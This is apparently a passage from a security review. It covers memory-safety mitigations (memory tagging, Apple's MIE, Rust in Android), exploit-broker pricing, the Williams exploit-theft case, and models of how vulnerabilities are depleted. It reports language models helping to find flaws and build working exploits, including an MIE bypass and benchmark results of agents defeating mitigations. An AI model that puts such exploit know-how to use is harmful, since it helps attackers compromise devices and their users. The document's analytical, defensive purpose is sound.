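The formulas were checked against simulations but not fitted to real attacks, and nobody knows whether λ for an actual flaw is nearer 0.1 or 10. The model also assumes that a patch protects every machine at once. In Qualys' data, about one machine in eight was still vulnerable 90 days after attacks were known, and attackers can keep multiplying on those machines long after the vendor has released the patch.

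## Mitigations and memory-safe languages

Attackers sometimes attack a machine before it has been patched, and nobody can patch a flaw that only an attacker knows about. Developers therefore also build defences against flaws they haven't found. A mitigation leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit or limits the damage. A memory-safe language instead removes a whole class of bug, because the compiler or the running program blocks any access to memory that the program should not touch.

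Mitigations and memory-safe languages both mainly target memory errors, which engineers first described in 1972. Half a century later, these errors were still among the leading causes of vulnerabilities in code that doesn't guarantee memory safety, according to Google's paper *Secure by Design* (2024).

### What each layer takes from an attacker

In the picture program from the patch-diffing example, an overlong title overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker could once put instructions in such a title and make the program run them. Operating systems now mark memory that holds data as non-executable, so the processor will not run anything stored there. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. In return-oriented programming, they chain together short pieces of that code by overwriting the addresses that determine where the program continues.

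Address randomization, which hindered attacks on PHP2Shell, makes this harder by hiding where the code is. Attackers often get past it with a second flaw that reveals an address, since they can use one address to work out the position of everything loaded alongside it.

Control-flow integrity checks where the program is about to jump and stops it if an attacker has changed the destination to one the program would never normally use. Since 2018, Apple's chips have also added a cryptographic signature to such addresses, so that an attacker can't simply replace one. Attackers can still change the program's data without changing its path, such as the value that records whether a user is an administrator.

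Sandboxing limits the damage if these defenses fail. An attacker who takes over the sandboxed part of a browser still needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Site Isolation, a feature of Chrome, also gives each website its own process, so a malicious page can't read data from a bank's page in the next tab. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which reports of bugs that let one site reach another's data fell from nine to two in six months, which is encouraging, though the numbers are very small.

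### Memory tagging

Memory tagging checks individual accesses to memory. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its version in 2019. It gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag (Tom's Hardware, *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI, gives root access*). Each pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, carries a tag too. If the tags differ, the processor blocks the access and the operating system can stop the program. The tags take up 4 bits for every 128 bits of memory, or about 3%.

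Four bits allow 16 different tags, so a stray pointer that lands on memory with a random tag will match it one time in 16. An attack that depends on one lucky match would succeed on about 63 of 1,000 phones and crash a program on the other 937, and those crashes make the attack hard to hide. An attacker has better odds against a program that restarts with new tags after each crash. The chance of at least one match in 11 attempts is 51% (1 − (15/16)¹¹).

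Tagging can catch the most common errors without relying on chance. The allocator, which hands out memory to the program, can give neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overlong title that runs straight into the next block always triggers the check. The allocator can also change a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which catches many cases of use after free, where a program keeps using memory it has already given back.

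Tagging has two weaknesses that more random tags would not fix. It can't detect an overflow within a block, because the whole block has the same tag. It also gives little protection once an attacker knows the tags. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* cites published attacks that revealed the tags on Google's Pixel phones by observing how the processor works ahead on instructions it expects to need.

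### Apple's version and its outside tests

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 in 2025. It combines memory tagging with allocators that store different types of data in separate regions, so an attacker can't easily place a useful target next to a block that overflows. These allocators work in units of 16 kilobytes, and the tags protect smaller blocks within a region.

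Apple also changed how tagging works. Arm's original design lets a device report a mismatch after the access has happened, which gives an attacker a moment to act, but MIE always checks before the access. The original design also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, but the revised version restricts it. To keep the tags secret, Apple designed its chips so that a tag can't affect the work the processor does ahead of time.

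Apple's own attack team tested MIE from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild real exploit chains, including six that Apple describes, but could not get any of them to work, even by substituting new bugs. The team also tried the recent flaws it thought were most likely to survive MIE. Apple concludes that the few memory errors still usable are too unreliable to support an attack.

On 25 April 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which also reported the first PHP2Shell flaw, used Claude Mythos Preview to help find two flaws in macOS that were reliable enough. By 1 May the firm had a working exploit for a Mac with MIE. The exploit gives an ordinary user account full control of the machine by changing data rather than the program's execution path. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE took human expertise.

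In October Calif took full control of an iPhone 18 Pro with MIE, and its control survived a restart. A week later it attacked another new iPhone model through the messaging apps Signal and iMessage. Apple fixed most of the flaws on 26 October, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). (On a phone, a jailbreak removes the maker's restrictions.)

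Calif used new flaws, so its results don't contradict Apple's report that it could not rebuild old exploit chains, but they count against Apple's broader conclusion that almost no usable memory errors remain. Nobody knows how much MIE slowed the team, because the same people did not attack a similar machine without it. A week is fast for such an exploit, but few attackers have both this much expertise and access to a restricted model.

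### Mitigations against language models

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, measured how much ordinary mitigations hinder language models working alone. They gave agents 898 flaws from real software, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours to build an exploit that runs code. They first switched off defences such as address randomization and a sandbox inside Chrome's JavaScript engine. Then they switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that the agents had solved:

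| Model | Exploits without the defences | Exploits with them | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The defences stopped most exploits, but they hindered the strongest models least. If that pattern continues, the same mitigations will stop a smaller share of attacks as models improve. The drop somewhat overstates the effect of the defences, because Wang and colleagues repeated only the successes, and an agent that solves a difficult task once may fail on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. On the other hand, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours in a longer test without the defences, so a patient attacker might do better than the table shows.

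In other tests, too, mitigations hindered attacks but did not always stop them. In *ExploitBench* (2026), only one publicly available model, GPT-5.5, got past the JavaScript engine's sandbox and redirected the program, and it did so for just one of the 41 bugs. *Aftershock* (2026) reports that agents gained higher privileges on Android despite address randomization, control-flow integrity and sandboxing.

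### How Rust prevents memory errors

Many memory-safe languages, such as Java, prevent use after free with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when nothing refers to it. Garbage collection takes time and gives programmers less control, so operating systems still rely heavily on C and C++. Rust offers similar control without a garbage collector, because its compiler works out in advance when the program can safely free memory.

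Every value in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects a program in which a reference might outlive the value. This example breaks the rule:

```
1   let title = String::from("Sunset");
2   let menu = &title;
3   drop(title);
4   println!("{}", menu);
```

Line 1 makes `title` the owner of some text, and line 2 lets `menu` borrow it. Line 3 frees the text, but line 4 tries to print it. The compiler rejects the program because `menu` is still used after line 3. An equivalent program in C would compile and then read freed memory, which might by then contain data an attacker put there.

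The compiler can't always prevent overflows in advance, because a length may come from a file that doesn't exist yet. Rust therefore also checks bounds while the program runs:

```
let mut space = [0u8; 16];
for i in 0..length {
    space[i] = file[i];
}
```

If the file gives a length of 200, the program copies 16 bytes and stops at the seventeenth. An attacker can still crash the picture viewer this way but can't overwrite adjacent memory.

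Some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C, need operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe` and have to make sure themselves that the code is correct.

### Fewer memory bugs in Android

The best evidence that memory-safe languages work outside small examples comes from Android. In 2019, Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in the system, 76% of the total. By September 2024, it had counted 27 for that year and projected 36 by year's end (Google, 2024), which Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives as 24% of the total. The Hacker News (2025) later put the 2024 count at fewer than 50. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

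Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024) argues that using memory-safe languages for new code is enough to start an exponential decline in memory-safety vulnerabilities, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code.

Suppose developers add 100 memory flaws a year and finders remove a third of the existing stock each year. The stock settles at 300, since a third of 300 is 100. Then the developers start writing most new code in Rust and add only 10 flaws a year:

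| Year | Flaws at the start | Found and fixed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 210 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 110 | 37 | 10 |
| 5 | 83 | 28 | 10 |
| 6 | 66 | 22 | 10 |

The number of memory vulnerabilities found each year falls by 78% in five years, though nobody has rewritten any of the old code. A Google simulation, described in TechRadar's *Google hails move to Rust for huge drop in memory vulnerabilities*, shows a similar drop even though the amount of memory-unsafe code keeps growing slowly.

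The same assumptions explain why Google starts with new code. After five years, only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the flaws in a piece of C++ remain. Writing a new component in Rust therefore prevents about seven and a half times as many flaws as rewriting a five-year-old component of the same size.

Rust code also seems to contain very few memory flaws. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. Vander Stoep adds that Google's developers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spend 25% less time in review. If so, Rust also saves work, though developers may use the two languages for different kinds of tasks.

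The one Rust flaw was an overflow in an image-reading library, in unsafe code, where Rust doesn't guarantee memory safety. Google found it before release. Even if it had reached users, a mitigation in Android's default allocator would have stopped an attack. The allocator puts inaccessible memory around large blocks, and any overflow into that memory crashes the program. However, not every Android phone uses that allocator.

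### How far the Android data support Rust

The share of Android vulnerabilities that Google reports as memory flaws depends on how many other flaws people find. If the 223 memory flaws in 2019 were 76% of the total, Android had about 70 other flaws that year. If the 36 in 2024 were 24%, it had about 114 others. If the number of others had stayed at 70, the memory share in 2024 would have been 34%. The share therefore fell partly because other classes grew, but the number of memory flaws also fell sharply.

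It is less certain that Rust caused most of that fall. Going from 223 to 36 in five years is an average drop of 31% a year. Even if Google had stopped adding memory flaws in 2019, finders would have had to remove 31% of the remaining ones every year. But Google's own C++ code in Android grew much faster than its Rust code until 2022. New code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, may account for some of the early decline. Google also suggests that making its old code safer helped. Nobody can separate these causes, because there is no comparable system whose developers kept writing new code mainly in C++ while doing everything else the same.

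The density comparison is more robust, though it rests on a single flaw in Rust code. If chance were the only source of error, the true density in Rust could be as high as about 1.1 flaws per million lines (the upper end of a 95% interval), still about 900 times lower than in C and C++. Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if they have found only a tenth of them, the density would be 2 per million lines, or 500 times lower than in C and C++.

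Google has found one memory vulnerability in the unsafe blocks of Android's Rust code, although a common objection to Rust is that these blocks undo its safety benefit. They make up about 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, and would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities if they were as flawed as C++ code. Vander Stoep thinks the count may be low because unsafe blocks get extra scrutiny and keep most of Rust's checks. Projects with less experienced reviewers might do worse.

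The argument about old code is weaker in 2026 than it was when Google made it. A falling number of reports can mean that few flaws are left, or that the remaining ones are too hard for current tools to find. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code is known, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were several times as frequent in late 2026 as in 2025. This shows that old code can look safer than it is until better tools arrive. The records cover the Linux kernel, Windows and other software, so they don't show that Android's old code has a similar number of undiscovered flaws.

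### Classes of bug beyond memory

Rust doesn't stop a program from showing one customer another customer's invoice. A memory-safe program can also depend on unsafe code beneath it. PHP programmers don't manage memory themselves, but the engine that runs their code is written in C, and both PHP2Shell flaws were in that engine.

Developers can still apply the same strategy to some other classes. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, describes an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was open to SQL injection. The program built each query by joining pieces of text, so a visitor could type part of a database command into a form and the database would run it. Reviewing the queries one by one would have taken a very long time, so the team wrote one function that takes the fixed query and the visitor's text separately, moved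 every query to it, and set the automatic build checks to reject any other method. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and prevented new ones.

Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, thinks that teams flooded with reports should do this even if individual repairs take longer. By his count, developers could address six of the ten most common types of flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 in a similar way, including the top three. His example is unusually favourable, because the queries all had the same structure and the team could change many with automatic search and replace. Rules about who may see which invoice differ between programs, so a single function is less likely to enforce them all.

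### The evidence for each defence

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences that people have proposed against language models that find vulnerabilities. A strong grade requires a measured improvement in security, in software that people actually use, which doesn't come only from a company selling the defence. A second organisation or several years of data must also confirm it. Only memory-safe languages got that grade. Six defences got a moderate grade and eight a weak one. These are some of them:

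| Defence | Grade | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Fall in Android's share of memory flaws |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | Moderate | A tailored Linux kernel exposed 50 to 85% less code |
| Splitting programs into isolated parts | Moderate | Fewer cross-site bugs in Chrome after Site Isolation |
| Scanning one's own code with language models | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
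| Proving code correct with language models | Weak | Proofs that parts of 123 libraries don't crash, for inputs of limited size |
| Giving users and programs only the rights they need | Weak | Advice from practitioners, with no measured effect |

The grades describe the strength of the evidence, so a good defence that nobody has measured can get a weak grade. Even the strong grade relies on several years of figures from Google that no other organisation has reproduced.

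According to Lbath and colleagues, no source has tested any of the 15 defences they list against attackers who use language models. The list doesn't include address randomization or memory tagging as separate entries, so the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Calif partly fill the gap. The lack of testing may matter less for memory-safe languages than for mitigations. A better attacker may find a new way around address randomization, but can't exploit an overflow that the language prevents, and would have to look for an unsafe block, a logic error or a flaw in the old C code instead.

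### Replacing old C code

Language models might help to replace that old code by translating it into Rust. This is hard because a C pointer doesn't record how long its block of memory is or which part of the program has to free it. A translator that works line by line has to put its output in unsafe blocks, where the old flaws remain. To produce safe Rust, a model has to work out lengths and ownership from the whole program and sometimes change the design.

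Models have translated C programs and libraries into safe Rust, but Lbath and colleagues found no example longer than a few thousand lines, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions. Someone also has to check that the translation behaves like the original. Running both on the same inputs helps, but it misses the same rare cases that fuzzers miss. A mistranslated permission check could make the Rust version less secure than the original, even though it is memory-safe.

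Another option is to replace only the parts most exposed to attackers. Chromium's developers have done this with the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON data, all of which can come from a malicious website. Where a rewrite would take too long, developers can isolate the old component, but they have to work out the boundary separately for each component.

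## Exploit markets and prices as a measure of defence

If mitigations make software harder to attack, working exploits should cost more. Advertised prices have risen. The broker Zerodium offered $500,000 for an iPhone exploit in 2015, and its rival Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024. Some researchers treat such prices as a measure of security because a single figure reflects every obstacle between an attacker and the target. But the price also depends on how many people want to buy, how long the exploit will keep working and what the seller risks.

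### How brokers buy and sell

Brokers test the exploits they buy and resell them to government agencies, their contractors, or spyware companies that build them into surveillance products. According to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* (2026), Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, sells to institutional clients. TrendAI owns the Zero Day Initiative, so it competes with brokers for flaws.

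The highest prices go to exploits that work in the field. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the qualities buyers want include reliability, a low risk of detection and control that survives a restart. Buyers pay most for zero-click exploits, which need no action by the victim, and less for one-click exploits, which need the victim to open something such as a link. Kovacs reports that Crowdfense's 2024 programme offered $10,000 to $9 million for a full exploit chain and a proportional amount for part of one.

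Many buyers also pay extra for exclusivity, a promise that the seller won't sell the exploit to anyone else. Suppose each customer's attacks have a 2% chance per month of revealing the flaw. With one customer the exploit lasts an average of 50 months, but with five it lasts about ten.

A buyer can't be sure an exploit works until it has tested the code, and the vendor may patch the flaw the following week. Brokers therefore often pay in instalments and stop paying if the exploit stops working. This gives the seller a reason to keep the flaw secret and to repair the exploit when a software update breaks it.

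### The Williams case

The best-documented sales come from a criminal case. Peter Williams rose to general manager of Trenchant, a contractor that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. From 2022 to 2025, he stole at least eight exploit components from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). The same day, the US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk (MeriTalk, *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*).

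Williams signed a separate contract for each component under a false name. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* gives some of the terms from court papers:

| Contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| First sale, 2022 | About $240,000, with further payments for keeping the exploit working |
| 4 December 2023 | $2 million for one tool |
| June 2025 | $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000 |
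| Undated support agreement | $10,000 a month for at least three months |

The contracts were worth up to $4 million, but the U.S. Attorney's Office says Williams received $1.3 million. He may have received somewhat more, because the court papers describe that sum as upfront payments. At least some of the rest never arrived because the FBI confronted him in August 2025, a month before the last payment on the June contract was due.

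The same goods were worth much more to Trenchant. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (2025) puts the company's loss at over $35 million. That figure appears to come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools accounted for about that much. The court ordered him to pay $11.3 million in restitution, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*. Even that is more than eight times what he is known to have received. A contractor can sell the same tool openly to several allied agencies and support it for years, while a thief has few buyers and can't sue them.

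The case also shows how hard it is to enforce exclusivity. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He later sold the Russians at least one more tool.

### Advertised prices since 2015

Brokers' public lists give the longest price series, though they show only the most a broker claims it will pay:

| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android | Chrome |
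|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | | $80,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | | |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | up to $20 million | up to $20 million | |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | up to $5 million | up to $3 million |
| 2025 | Advance Security Solutions | up to $20 million | up to $20 million | |
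| April 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $2–3 million on phones, $1.5 million on desktops |

Zerodium's 2015 and 2016 iPhone prices come from *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016), its Chrome price comes from *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Security Affairs), and its 2019 prices come from Paganini (2019). Crowdfense's 2019 offer comes from Security Affairs, and its 2024 list comes from 9to5Mac. Kovacs reports Operation Zero's offer, Red Hot Cyber reports Advance Security Solutions' offer, and TrendAI reports the April 2026 prices.

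The highest price for an iPhone exploit on a Zerodium or Crowdfense list rose fourteenfold from 2015 to 2024, but this compares two brokers and slightly different goods. The 2015 starting point is also uncertain, because *Jailbreaks wanted* (Hackett, 2015) reports that Zerodium made a separate $1 million offer for iPhone hacks that September. Each broker's own list price rose less. Zerodium's rose fourfold in four years, mostly by September 2016, and Crowdfense's rose at most 2.3-fold in the five years to 2024, then stayed the same until at least April 2026.

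Market prices can change while a broker's public price list stays the same. After Operation Zero made its $20 million offer, Zelenyuk said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists suggested. He had an interest in making his own price look normal, but brokers have little reason to update a public list if sellers contact them anyway.

Few brokers still publish price lists. TrendAI treats Crowdfense's list as current and Zerodium's as historical. It found only an archived copy of the list from Nvwa, a Chinese buyer whose website has closed. The US Treasury has sanctioned both brokers that offered $20 million. Other firms have never published prices and deal only with a closed group of countries, according to Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There Are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*.

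### What buyers have actually paid

Reports of completed sales are scattered. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects many of them, but AI agents compiled it, so its figures need checking against the original reports. It cites a Washington Post report that the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into one locked iPhone. It also lists purchases recorded in the leaked e-mails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, which paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit first offered at $100,000 and $95,000 for a Windows exploit first offered at $150,000.

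In the one case where court records allow a comparison, the broker Operation Zero agreed to roughly its advertised price but paid it in stages. According to the court papers, its $2 million contract with Williams was consistent with a reward it had advertised three months earlier. The compilation argues that brokers pay far less than they advertise, because Operation Zero offered $20 million but paid Williams an average of about $162,500 for each of eight exploits. That comparison is misleading because the $20 million was for a complete chain that takes over a phone, while Williams sold components, and the average leaves out money the broker still owed him.

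### The cost to break a system

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, meaning the least an attacker must spend on a working attack. Attackers who expect to gain less from an exploit than its price have no reason to buy it.

Market prices can help estimate P. If someone sells an exploit for $2 million, P is at most $2 million for anyone who can deal with that seller. If a trustworthy buyer offers $2 million for years and nobody accepts, P is probably higher. Brokers' price lists are hard to use this way because outsiders don't know whether anyone accepted the offers. An offer can also go unclaimed because finders have legal or moral objections, even if the exploit is easy to build. Williams stole the exploits he sold, so his prices don't show what those exploits cost to develop.

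The deterrence argument also assumes that the attacker uses the exploit once. Suppose an iPhone exploit costs $6 million, and each attack has a fixed chance q of exposing the flaw, after which Apple patches it. The exploit then works on an average of 1/q phones, so the cost per phone is $6 million × q:

| Chance that one attack exposes the flaw | Average number of phones | Cost per phone |
|---|---|---|
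| 10% | 10 | $600,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $60,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $6,000 |

The cost in the first row would deter a thief who expects to steal $200,000 from each phone, but the costs in the other two rows would not. Apple could double the cost per phone by making exploits twice as expensive or by catching attacks twice as often. In practice the cost per phone is even lower, because the attacker can keep using the exploit on phones whose owners haven't installed the patch.

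Spyware companies spread the cost of an exploit over many customers as well as many targets, so a police force that could never afford to buy the exploit could still afford to use it. According to a price list that the New York Times published in 2016, which *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* also cites, the Israeli company NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. Another hundred targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. At the time, Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for one iPhone exploit.

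This arrangement has become common. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to such companies and their customers than to traditional government espionage groups.

### What else moves the price

Labour explains little of an exploit's price. Ablon and Bogart studied the BUSBY collection and concluded that most of the price comes from the exploit's value to the buyer and the lack of supply. The median time to build a BUSBY exploit was 22 days, which would cost $44,000 at $2,000 a day, a small part of what brokers advertise for phone exploits. That figure excludes the time spent finding the flaw, and an exploit chain for a modern phone takes much more work than most BUSBY exploits did. Still, a price set mainly by demand can double without the software getting any harder to attack.

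Zerodium's September 2019 price list, the first on which Android exploits cost more than iPhone exploits, shows how hard it is to tell why exploit prices change. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) gives improved Android security as a possible reason. But Zerodium also cut its price for one-click iPhone exploits, citing market trends, and sellers told Vice that they had never seen so many iPhone exploits on offer. Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni of Crowdfense said that some important people were switching to Android, which increased demand for Android exploits and made them more valuable. An Android exploit may also fail on other versions of the system, so an exploit chain that works on many phones is rarer. All of these explanations could be true at once, and only some of them mean that Android had become safer.

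An exploit's price can fall when security improves, because faster detection and patching shorten the time a buyer can expect to use it. Suppose a spy agency values access to iPhones at $100,000 a month. It would pay up to $6 million for an exploit that lasts five years but only $600,000 for one that lasts six months. ForkLog reports that faster updates by Apple and Google shortened exploits' lives and increased brokers' risks by the mid-2020s. Advertised prices rose anyway, perhaps because new exploits also became harder to build or because buyers had more money.

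Legal risk, by contrast, raises prices. A finder who might go to prison for dealing with a sanctioned broker will want more money. Operation Zero might therefore have to raise its offers after February 2026 even if phone security has not changed.

### Cheaper ways in

An attacker can get a company's data by breaking into a network device instead of an iPhone. On its April 2026 list, Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet device, and $50,000 for one on a home router from D-Link or Netgear. An iPhone exploit costs at least 50 times as much as one for a corporate firewall. TrendAI argues that exploits for such devices are underpriced, because a single one has let attackers into hundreds of organisations. TrendAI sells network security, so it has an interest in this argument, but the price gap comes from Crowdfense's list.

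Breaking into an organisation costs only as much as attacking its cheapest weak point. Suppose a company's phones cost $6 million to attack, its firewall costs $100,000 to attack, and a criminal sells one employee's password for $500. If the phones become twice as expensive to attack, the company is no safer from someone who can use the password. An old flaw that the company hasn't patched may cost almost nothing to exploit.

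Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days suggest that attackers switch targets. The total was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so it didn't decline steadily as phones and browsers became harder to attack. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Zero-days in business products rose from 36 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, or from 46% to 48% of the total, the highest number and share so far. About half of the 43 were in security and networking products. State espionage groups used just over half of their zero-days against these products and other devices at the edge of a network.

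The rise from 46% to 48% is too small to prove much on its own, and the counts include only detected attacks. Charrier and colleagues think browser defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding, which would make browser attacks look rarer than they are. Attacks on firewalls are probably undercounted too, because most firewalls can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders.

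Counting flaws can also make a safer product look less safe. Zero-days in phone operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because several attack chains now needed three or more flaws. If attackers run five campaigns a year and each needs three flaws instead of two, the count rises from 10 to 15 even though every campaign has become harder.

Attackers cannot always switch to an easier target. A government that wants to read a journalist's encrypted messages may have to break into the phone, so the high price of an iPhone exploit still protects many people from buyers with small budgets. It does much less to protect an organisation whose firewall is easier to attack.

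### What cheap AI exploits should do to prices

If language models make exploits cheaper to develop, more people can supply them and prices should fall. Pesoli and colleagues explain why the fall may be small. In their model, price depends on how useful and scarce an exploit is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal and disclosure risks, and what alternatives are available. Production cost affects price only by limiting supply.

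One part of an exploit chain can also stay scarce. Suppose a $6 million phone chain consists of a browser flaw worth $1 million, a sandbox escape worth $4 million, and testing and maintenance worth $1 million. If a model makes browser flaws almost free, the total falls to about $5 million. The price collapses only if the model can also produce sandbox escapes.

Exploits already cost far less to produce in laboratory tests than brokers offer for them. In Epoch AI's test, GLM 5.3 attacked each Firefox release for roughly $1,000, while Crowdfense offered $300,000 for a full Firefox chain in its April price list. Anthropic's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, compared with $100,000 on the same list for an exploit that gives an ordinary Windows user full control. But the models worked largely from published fixes, so those exploits would work only until users updated, whereas a broker's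 customer wants a flaw that may stay secret for years. The comparison is closest for the Firefox sandbox escape, which GLM 5.3 found without a published fix.

No public data yet show how AI has affected broker prices. TrendAI checked Crowdfense's price list on 4 April 2026, three days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the list can't reflect the model's release. Google has since cut some Chrome bounties and raised those for complete attacks on phones. If brokers face the same change in supply, they will probably cut their offers for single flaws before cutting those for zero-click chains.

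Lower offers would still be hard to interpret. They could mean that exploits had become easy to build, which is bad for users, or that vendors were using the same models to find the same flaws and patch them sooner, which is good for them. Large buyers may also develop more exploits themselves and stop using brokers, and public prices would then cover even less of the market.

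## Does fixing vulnerabilities use up the supply?

Vendors and exploit sellers search the same code, so each flaw that a vendor fixes is one fewer for attackers to find. Whether attackers ever run short depends on how many unreported vulnerabilities the code contains, called the latent stock, and on how fast developers add new ones.

### The stock-and-flow model

Suppose developers add a flaws a year, and people find and fix a share h of the stock each year. A stock of N flaws then changes each year by

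a − hN

The stock of unfixed flaws, N, stops changing when the number fixed each year, hN, equals the number added each year, a, so it settles at N = a/h. If developers add 100 flaws a year and people find and fix 20% of the stock each year, the stock settles at 500 and people report 100 flaws a year.

Now suppose a better tool doubles h to 40%:

| Year | Flaws at the start | Found and fixed | Added |
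|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 100 |
| 3 | 340 | 136 | 100 |
| 4 | 304 | 122 | 100 |
| 5 | 282 | 113 | 100 |
| 10 | 253 | 101 | 100 |

Reports double immediately, then fall back towards 100 a year, while the stock falls towards 250. The earlier Android example used the same arithmetic, but developers added fewer flaws and h stayed constant.

Once the stock has settled, finders report as many flaws a year as developers add, however good the finders are. The long-run number of reports therefore depends on a alone and doesn't reveal the size of the stock. The first year after a change can be even more misleading:

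| Change | Reports in the first year | Reports in the long run | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Finders become twice as effective | 200 | 100 | 250 |
| Finders become half as effective | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Developers add twice as many flaws | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Developers add half as many flaws | 100 | 50 | 250 |

A program that gets 50 reports a year could contain 250 flaws, or a number that is growing towards 1,000 because people have stopped looking. So neither a surge in reports nor its end shows by itself how secure the code is.

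### Hard flaws, new tools and faulty fixes

Some flaws are harder to find than others, as shown by the increasing effort needed to find each new bug by fuzzing, but the model assumes they are all equally easy to find. Suppose that 80 of the 100 flaws added each year are easy to find and 20 are hard, and that each year finders catch half of the easy flaws in the stock but only 5% of the hard ones. Reports still settle at 100 a year, but the stock then contains 160 easy flaws and 400 hard ones.

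Suppose developers then stop changing the program. In the fifth year, finders report only 21 flaws, about a fifth as many as in the first. The code looks nearly clean, but 315 of the original 560 flaws remain at the end of that year, almost all of them hard.

A new kind of tool can make hard flaws easy to find. If developers had kept working on the program and a new tool let finders catch 25% of the hard flaws a year instead of 5%, reports would jump from 100 to 180. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier reports, which covered only what the old tools could find. Gaynor recalls that something similar happened when coverage-guided fuzzers became good enough to find a fair number of vulnerabilities in almost any parser.

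Some fixes also leave the flaw in place or add a new one. If the average fix leaves behind f flaws, the stock settles at a/(h(1 − f)). At the 7% failure rate that Li and Paxson found for open-source security fixes, the stock in the first example would be 538 instead of 500. It would double if half of all fixes failed. The stock would keep growing only if the average fix left behind at least one flaw.

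### Looking for depletion in old releases

An old release of a program is a simpler test because developers have stopped adding features to it. If people keep searching equally hard, they should report fewer vulnerabilities as fewer remain to be found.

Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for a decline in the rate at which flaws were found, using ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Rescorla first examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 flaws each. His regressions showed no statistically significant decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws from many programs by the year the flaws first shipped. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

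Rescorla also pooled all 1,391 flaws, although this exaggerates depletion because recent programs can't yet contain old flaws. Even with this bias, he estimated that finding half of the flaws would take about two and a half years. Severe flaws did not run out faster than the rest.

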